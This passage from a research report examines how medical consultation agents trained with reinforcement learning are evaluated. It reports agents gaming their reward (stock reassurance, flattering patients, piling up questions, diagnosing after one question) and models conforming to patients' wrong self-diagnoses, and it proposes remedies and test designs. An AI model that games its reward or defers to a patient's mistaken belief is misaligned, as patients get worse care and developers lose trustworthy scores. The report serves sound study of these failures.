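*Repeated safety phrases* probably arise in the same way. A rubric for the whole consultation rewards the agent once for telling the patient to seek help if the symptoms get worse, while a judge that scores each turn may reward it every time. *Doctor-R1* mentions only the possibility that an agent might repeat safe questions to collect reward, so there is much less evidence for this than for token empathy.

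The clearest direct evidence from conversations comes from counselling. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling agent against a *preference model*, which had learned from psychologists' choices to predict which replies they tend to prefer. The agent wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, with no rubric or diagnosis involved. The preference model's score kept rising, but the agent's performance on MindEval, a benchmark of ten-turn counselling conversations with a separate judge, improved at first and then declined.

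Another language model read samples of the training conversations and described habits that the preference model seemed to reward. These included asking several questions at once, offering the patient ready-made answers, praising ordinary remarks, opening with stock reassurance and closing with a routine "Anything else I can support you with?" Baldo and colleagues do not report how common each habit was in these conversations. In a related run that trained on single replies, more than 90% of the final replies showed at least one such habit, and about 60% began with "Okay".

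Removing the judge would not solve the problem either. In Murphy and Saenz's simulated clinics, a simple program scored every decision exactly, and agents still learned to make a decision after asking only one question.

### Repairing the reward

Some remedies act before training. *RubricArmor* (2026) aims to repair defects in rubrics before an agent can exploit them. The editing test from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* would also be easy to apply to consultations. A developer could delete the decisive question and the patient's answer from a good transcript, insert three routine questions, and see whether the reward falls.

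Baldo and colleagues instead repair the reward during training. Every five steps, a language model looks for habits in the attempts that scored well and may add a penalty for one of them. A judge then subtracts 0.5 for each penalised habit it finds, and the system drops penalties that are no longer needed. In the single-reply experiment, the agent finished at 3.80 on MindEval's 1-to-6 scale, compared with 3.37 without the penalties. The method also prevented the decline in the multi-turn experiment. However, each penalty in that experiment applies only once per conversation, so after an agent has asked one double question, asking more adds no further penalty.

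Correcting the preference model itself was less successful. Baldo and colleagues retrained it on about 15,000 new comparisons that favoured replies without the known habits. The new agent's MindEval score again rose and then fell, and it developed mostly different habits. This is a good reason to keep looking for exploits throughout training.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out criteria at random so that the agent cannot adapt to a fixed rubric. This may make a judge's quirks harder to exploit, but easy points can still offset a critical miss. In the ten-criterion example, the reply without a referral would still score 0.9 on average. The paper's monitoring method could be useful on its own. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another model family regrades replies to unfamiliar questions and counts the criteria that only the training judge marked as met.

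A veto prevents offsetting. *CARE* (2026) sets the reward to zero if a reply violates any of the criteria added to prevent exploits. The same rule could apply to a missed emergency, and the 3-point penalty for a missed red flag in *ResidencyRL* already has much the same effect. But with vetoes, a single false report of a violation removes the whole reward. If a rubric has five vetoes and the judge wrongly reports a violation of each one 5% of the time, independently, 23% of faultless consultations would score zero.

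Limiting how far training can move the model is less promising. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a strong penalty for departing from the original model kept appropriateness at 49.3 under the weighted sum, but coverage reached only 28.4, so the agent learned very little.

In the same paper, plain imitation worked surprisingly well: the researchers fine-tuned the model on replies that had each scored best of six under a rubric. Its appropriateness score rose to 66.3, above the untrained model's, and its HealthBench score matched ProRubric's. The rubric was evidently good enough to choose between a few replies, even though training against it for hundreds of steps did harm. However, the fine-tuned model lost 5.7 points on MedQA, and imitation does not directly teach an agent when another question is worth asking.

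Grouping could help with that. One group might require the agent to ask for the name of the blood pressure pill, recognise that lisinopril can cause the swelling, and tell the patient to stop taking it. The agent would then get no reward for asking the question unless it used the answer. But an agent early in training might rarely complete the whole group, and GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt scores zero. When the researchers put all the criteria for a question into a single group, every attempt received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets of attempts. They name interactive dialogue as a next step but have not yet tried grouping there.

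## Checking whether the agent really asks better questions

An agent can adapt to the quirks of the cases, simulated patient and judge used in training, so an evaluation should change all three. It should also measure the agent's questioning, because an agent that only gets better at diagnosis will get more cases right while asking the same questions as before. Better diagnosis seems to explain much of the *ResidencyRL* agent's gain on CRAFT-MD.

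### What four benchmarks test

In *MediQ* (2024), the agent starts with part of a patient's information. After each reply it decides whether to ask for more or give its final answer.

CRAFT-MD, a benchmark by Johri and colleagues, turns exam vignettes into conversations. In one case, a 65-year-old man has had a dry, painful lower lip for four weeks. His work as a farmer and his history of several skin cancers both point to actinic cheilitis, a form of sun damage. An agent that asks only about the lip would miss these clues.

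*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) added medical tests. The agent questions a simulated patient, who may have biases, and requests test results from a separate "measurement" program (described in *Adaptive Reasoning and Acting in Medical Language Agents*, 2024). In the version that *Medmarks* (2026) uses, the agent has 20 turns by default, and another model decides whether its diagnosis matches the record. Schmidgall and colleagues found that accuracy on exam cases could fall to less than a tenth of its original level in the *AgentClinic* format. A drop that large probably comes from trouble with the format as well as poor questions.

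*The Dialogue That Heals* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAQuE, which scores the conversation as well as the diagnosis. It splits each of its 2,824 cases into about 24 single facts. The simulated patient reveals at most three facts per reply, and may be vague, forgetful or upset.

| Benchmark | What it presents | What it hides | What it scores | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
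| MediQ | Part of a case | The remaining facts | Final answer and length of conversation | Difficult patients, and how well the agent communicates |
| CRAFT-MD | A patient with a complaint | The rest of the vignette | Diagnosis | How the agent obtained the facts |
| AgentClinic | A patient and a source of test results | History and results | Diagnosis | Whether the questions were useful or repetitive |
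| MAQuE | A patient with a particular manner, and a list of possible diagnoses | Facts, released a few at a time | Diagnosis and nine other measures | Treatment, and whether a fact could change the decision |

Several of these benchmarks share cases, so good results on them are less independent than they look. MAQuE takes 1,257 of its cases from MedQA, 140 from CRAFT-MD and 92 from AgentClinic, which together make up 53% of the total. AgentClinic also uses MedQA cases. Several agents in earlier sections were trained on MedQA, so their developers would have to check for shared cases before treating MAQuE as a new test. Three of MAQuE's five authors also wrote *Doctor-R1*, which reports its main conversational results on MAQuE.

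### Holding the diagnosis fixed

One way to isolate the effect of the questions is to have one separate model make every diagnosis. *ALFA* (2025) does this with MediQ, which has separate modules for deciding when to stop, choosing a question and giving the final answer. The same Llama model decides when to stop and gives the final answer, while the model that writes the questions changes, so any difference in accuracy beyond chance must come from the questions.

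Gong and colleagues use GPT-5 as the diagnostician for every agent they test. An agent may ask questions for up to ten rounds. The table shows some of their results, with two reference points.

| Who asked the questions | Correct diagnosis by GPT-5 (%) | Facts covered (%) | Average questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (main complaint only) | 40.4 | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.5 | 22.6 | 5.1 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 57.8 | 33.8 | 9.9 |
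| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 32.2 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.2 | 38.5 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69.2 | 37.4 | 9.6 |
| Nobody (full record) | 85.2 | | |

Scores are 44.8 points higher with the full record than with the complaint alone. GPT-4o's questions recovered 28.8 of those points, or 64%. DeepSeek-V3 recovered 34%, largely because it stopped after about five questions.

Baichuan-M2 is the only model in the table whose developers used reinforcement learning specifically for medical conversations. It covered slightly more facts than the much smaller Qwen3-8B in the same number of questions, yet GPT-5's diagnostic accuracy was 7 points lower when it used Baichuan-M2's conversations. Gong and colleagues write that Baichuan-M2 has the best task success among open-source models. Their figures support this for the medical models they tested, but at least three other open-source models scored higher. The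 comparison doesn't include Baichuan-M2 before training, so it can't show whether training helped or harmed its questioning.

A fixed diagnostician could make an agent look too hasty or too slow even when it stops at the right moment for its own abilities. The agent decides when to stop based on what it can work out from the answers, but GPT-5 may need fewer facts or different ones.

### Measuring the conversation

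*Coverage* is the share of items on a checklist that the agent's questions bring out. Thawinwisan, Liu and colleagues measured it in *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* (2026), with much more human involvement than most studies of these agents. They prepared 66 primary care cases, two for each of 33 symptoms, and two physicians wrote a checklist for each case from its description. Six people without medical training played the patients from scripts, and each kept the same 11 cases for every chatbot. Three other physicians then marked which items each conversation covered. All three agreed on 82% of items, and the majority decided the rest.

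The chatbot was Qwen3-14B, without further training. Thawinwisan and colleagues gave it either a detailed history-taking prompt or a minimal one, and switched its private reasoning ("thinking") on or off. They also tested a commercial symptom checker that uses fixed multiple-choice questions.

| System | All items (%) | Past illnesses (%) | Family history (%) | Social history (%) | Conversations with repeated questions |
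|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed prompt, thinking | 72.3 | 93.0 | 98.2 | 45.3 | 4 of 66 |
| Detailed prompt, no thinking | 59.8 | 36.0 | 7.1 | 12.0 | 7 of 66 |
| Minimal prompt, thinking | 60.5 | 53.5 | 58.9 | 19.3 | 3 of 66 |
| Minimal prompt, no thinking | 54.0 | 45.6 | 21.4 | 21.1 | 10 of 66 |
| Symptom checker | 51.1 | 94.7 | 3.6 | 11.4 | |

A better prompt and some thinking raised coverage by 18 points, while reinforcement learning raised *Doctor-R1*'s coverage on MAQuE by 5 points. We can't use these gains to rank the methods because the two scales differ, but a trained agent should at least beat its own starting model when that model is given a good prompt.

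Prompts don't always help, though. When Gong and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to cover the standard parts of a medical history, its coverage on MAQuE fell from 39.5% to 35.0%, and its diagnoses became slightly less accurate.

The family history column shows how much a turn limit can affect coverage. The detailed prompt put family history near the end of the interview, and the system cut off every conversation after 15 turns without warning the chatbot. When it ran without thinking, the chatbot probably spent too long on the present illness and ran out of turns. On MAQuE, ten replies of at most three facts each can reveal only 30 facts, but the average case from MedQA has 36, so even a perfect questioner would cover only about 83% of it.

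Coverage also counts a decisive fact the same as an incidental one. The study of the 66 cases did not measure diagnosis, so it can't show whether the extra 18 points would have helped a doctor. It would be more informative to report separately how often the agent obtained the few facts that could change the decision.

Repeated questions are a warning sign, but some repetition is good practice. Thawinwisan and colleagues did not count a question as repeated if the patient had not clearly answered it before. Only one researcher did the counting, so the small differences between versions are only suggestive. Agents sometimes put several questions into one message, so an evaluation should count questions as well as turns.

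Scores from a model judge can also change when the agent has not. Gong and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini question increasingly realistic patients:

| Simulated patient | Correct diagnosis (%) | Coverage (%) | Empathy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 57.6 | 51.3 | 41.5 |
| Reveals few facts at a time | 56.8 | 43.8 | 41.4 |
| Also uses varied everyday language | 52.0 | 39.7 | 43.4 |
| Also forgetful or emotional | 51.4 | 39.5 | 71.7 |

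The same model seemed far more empathetic once patients became upset, presumably because they gave it more occasions to show concern. An empathy score therefore means little unless every agent sees the same kinds of patient. GPT-4o-mini also played both the patient and the judge in MAQuE. Its ratings of empathy, coherence and role-keeping agreed closely with those of seven people without medical training, but its clarity ratings agreed less well. Gong and colleagues report no such check for coverage or relevance, and the judge's printed instructions for the two are almost identical.

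### Trials with real patients

Feng and colleagues tested their trained agent, DoctorAgent-RL, with real patients in the longer version of their paper, *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They recruited 20 people, from their 20s to their 80s, who consulted the agent online about their own health problems, which covered 15 common types of disease. Professional evaluators then scored the conversations.

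The agent's diagnosis exactly matched the reference diagnosis for 14 of 20 patients (70%). With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. The paper does not explain how the researchers established the reference diagnoses. It also describes no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the original model, GPT-4o or a short questionnaire would have done as well. The trial shows that the agent can hold a consultation with a real person, but not that reinforcement learning improved its questions, although Feng and colleagues conclude that the agent has bridged the gap between simulation and reality.

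Further evidence that DoctorAgent-RL asks better questions comes from simulation. Evaluators who did not know which model was which rated conversations from 100 test cases and gave DoctorAgent-RL the highest scores for diagnosis, question quality and coverage. The judges were different this time, but the cases and the simulated patient still came from the researchers' own system.

Google's AMIE has had a larger trial. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, invited patients with urgent care appointments at a Boston primary care clinic to talk to AMIE by text beforehand. One hundred patients completed the conversation, and 98 of them attended their appointments. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it. Eight weeks later, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed the patients' records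 and determined the final diagnoses.

AMIE's first diagnosis was correct, or very close, for 56% of patients. The correct diagnosis was in its top three for 75% and on its list of up to seven for 90%. Reviewers who did not know the source rated AMIE's lists and management plans about as highly as the clinic's, although they found the clinic's plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage, since they could examine the patients, read their records and see AMIE's conversation.

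This is encouraging evidence for medical dialogue agents, but it does not test the training methods in this report. The system ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and later on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, without medical fine-tuning. Its developers used clinicians' feedback and simulated dialogues to refine its prompts and conversation phases. Another version of AMIE does include a model with additional training. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared that version with 21 primary care doctors, but actors played the patients.

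The clinic study also provides little evidence about emergencies. Staff had already screened out patients who needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded patients with known pregnancies or mental health complaints. No supervisor had to stop a conversation, but the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%, even among these lower-risk patients.

In 43 of the 98 cases, the physician reviewers considered it acceptable that AMIE had not asked about family history, so a checklist that always requires that question would penalise reasonable consultations. A fall in the model's own uncertainty is also poor evidence that its questions are working, because AMIE became less uncertain as its conversations went on, whether or not its final list was correct, and neither its confidence nor its entropy predicted its accuracy.

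### Why simulated users can mislead

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised study with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read a medical scenario as though it were happening to them, then named possible conditions and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all 2024 models. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

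When the models received the whole scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. In conversations with participants, they mentioned one in about 69% of cases. The participants then named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group, and were no better than that group at choosing what to do.

Two drops contributed to this result. The first, of about 26 points, arose because the models often got too little information or misread what they got. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Training a model to ask better questions could reduce this drop. The second, of at least 34 points, came after a model had mentioned a relevant condition, so better questions would not fix it unless the model also explained its conclusions more clearly.

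Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with language models in place of the participants. The medical models scored better with these simulated users than with people, the scores varied less realistically, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated. Exam scores were no better at predicting how people would do. In several cases a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a scenario's conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer.

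The participants were not ill, and these older models had not been trained to take histories. A newer agent that leads the conversation might get much more information from people. But the weak correlation is still a serious problem, because developers use simulated patients both to train agents and to choose between them. If the agents rank differently with real people, a developer could pick the wrong one even without any reward hacking.

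### Patients who have already made up their minds

Real patients often arrive with a diagnosis in mind. Zuo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini choose the most plausible of the three wrong exam answers for each simulated patient to believe. The patient insisted on that diagnosis for three rounds of conversation. Even Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most resistant of the six models tested, lost 7 points of accuracy.

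Telling the models to watch for bias, to consider every relevant medical aspect, or to separate facts from opinions did not reliably help. Neither did making their word choices less random.

Zuo and colleagues also report that more than a third of the errors matched the patient's mistaken belief, and see this as a sign that the models were conforming to the patient. That figure alone is weak evidence, much weaker than the fall in accuracy. A third of errors would match by chance, since each question had three wrong answers, and the patient's belief was deliberately chosen as the most tempting. A better test would count how often the models chose the same wrong answer when the patient did not favour it.

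The experiment tests whether a model can resist a misleading account more than whether it can ask good questions, since the patient presented the case in detail at the start. It would be easy to have the patient withhold the contrary facts until the agent asks for them, and to have the evaluator record whether the agent looks for evidence against the patient's theory.

### An evaluation plan for one agent

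Suppose a team has trained an agent with GRPO, using a reward for the correct diagnosis and a rubric for the history, and wants to know whether the agent asks better questions than before.

The evaluation should compare four versions on the same cases and with the same turn limit: the original model, the original model with a detailed prompt and thinking switched on, the model after its supervised warm start, and the final agent. Comparing the final agent with the second version shows whether training achieved more than good instructions would have. Comparing it with the third shows what reinforcement learning added beyond imitation. The team should also repeat the training at least three times, because more test cases can't show whether one run was lucky.

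The cases should come from a source not used in training and include healthy people with minor complaints. A model from another family should play most of the patients, with people playing the rest from scripts. Physicians should judge a sample of conversations without knowing which version of the agent produced them. A panel of other judge models can judge the rest, although it will miss anything the rubric leaves out.

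The most informative step is to swap the conversations. Each model diagnoses from its own conversations and from the other's, after the team has removed any remarks that give away what the questioner suspected. The results might look like these invented figures:

| Who asked the questions | Original model diagnoses | Trained model diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58% | 63% |
| Trained model | 59% | 64% |

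The trained agent scores 6 points higher overall, but only 1 of those points comes from its questions, and the other 5 come from interpreting the answers better. If the original model had instead scored 64% when given the trained agent's conversations, the team would have good evidence of better questioning.

Other patterns would suggest that the agent has learned to exploit its reward:

| Result | Likely explanation |
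|---|---|
| The training judge's score rises but the physicians' ratings do not | The agent exploits the judge |
| Coverage rises but the agent finds no more decisive facts | It asks checklist questions |
| The gain disappears with a different simulated patient | It relies on habits of the training simulator |
| Accuracy rises almost as much when every reply is "Unknown" | It has become better at guessing from the opening complaint |
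| The average score rises but more emergencies go home | It commits too early |
| Fewer emergencies go home but far more well patients go to hospital | It treats everyone as high-risk |

The last two patterns require enough emergencies to measure. If the true share of missed emergencies is p, estimating it to within e either way, with 95% confidence, takes about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

emergency cases. The table applies this formula and standard calculations for comparing two agents, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

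| Aim | Emergency cases needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate a miss rate of about 10% to within 5 points | 139 |
| Estimate a miss rate of about 5% to within 2 points | 457 |
| Show that the rate is below 1%, if the agent misses none | 299 |
| Detect a fall from 10% to 5%, with different cases for each agent | About 430 for each agent |
| Detect the same fall, with both agents seeing the same cases | About 280 |

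The last figure assumes that the trained agent catches 7% of emergencies that the original missed, and misses 2% that the original caught. Using the same cases for both agents saves effort because differences in case difficulty cancel out.

Small samples can be very misleading. One of Murphy and Saenz's tests had two emergencies, and an agent that handles both correctly could still have a true miss rate of 78%. With 14 correct out of 14, the rate could still be 19%. Running each case many times helps less than the number of conversations suggests. Twelve attempts at each of 14 patients make 168 conversations, but if attempts at the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as 26 separate patients.

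If one patient in a hundred has an emergency, a random sample would need about 13,900 consultations to include 139 emergencies. The team should therefore add emergencies deliberately and report their results separately. To calculate an overall average, the team should weight each group by how common it is in the clinic where the agent would work.

People can play the emergency patients from scripts, because relying on an unproven agent would be unsafe when someone may be having a heart attack. For ordinary complaints, the next step is a supervised trial in which patients are randomly assigned to talk to either the trained agent or the original model with the detailed prompt. Detecting a rise in correct diagnoses from 70% to 80% would take about 290 patients in each group. Doctors could establish the diagnoses from the patients' records some weeks later, as in the AMIE study.
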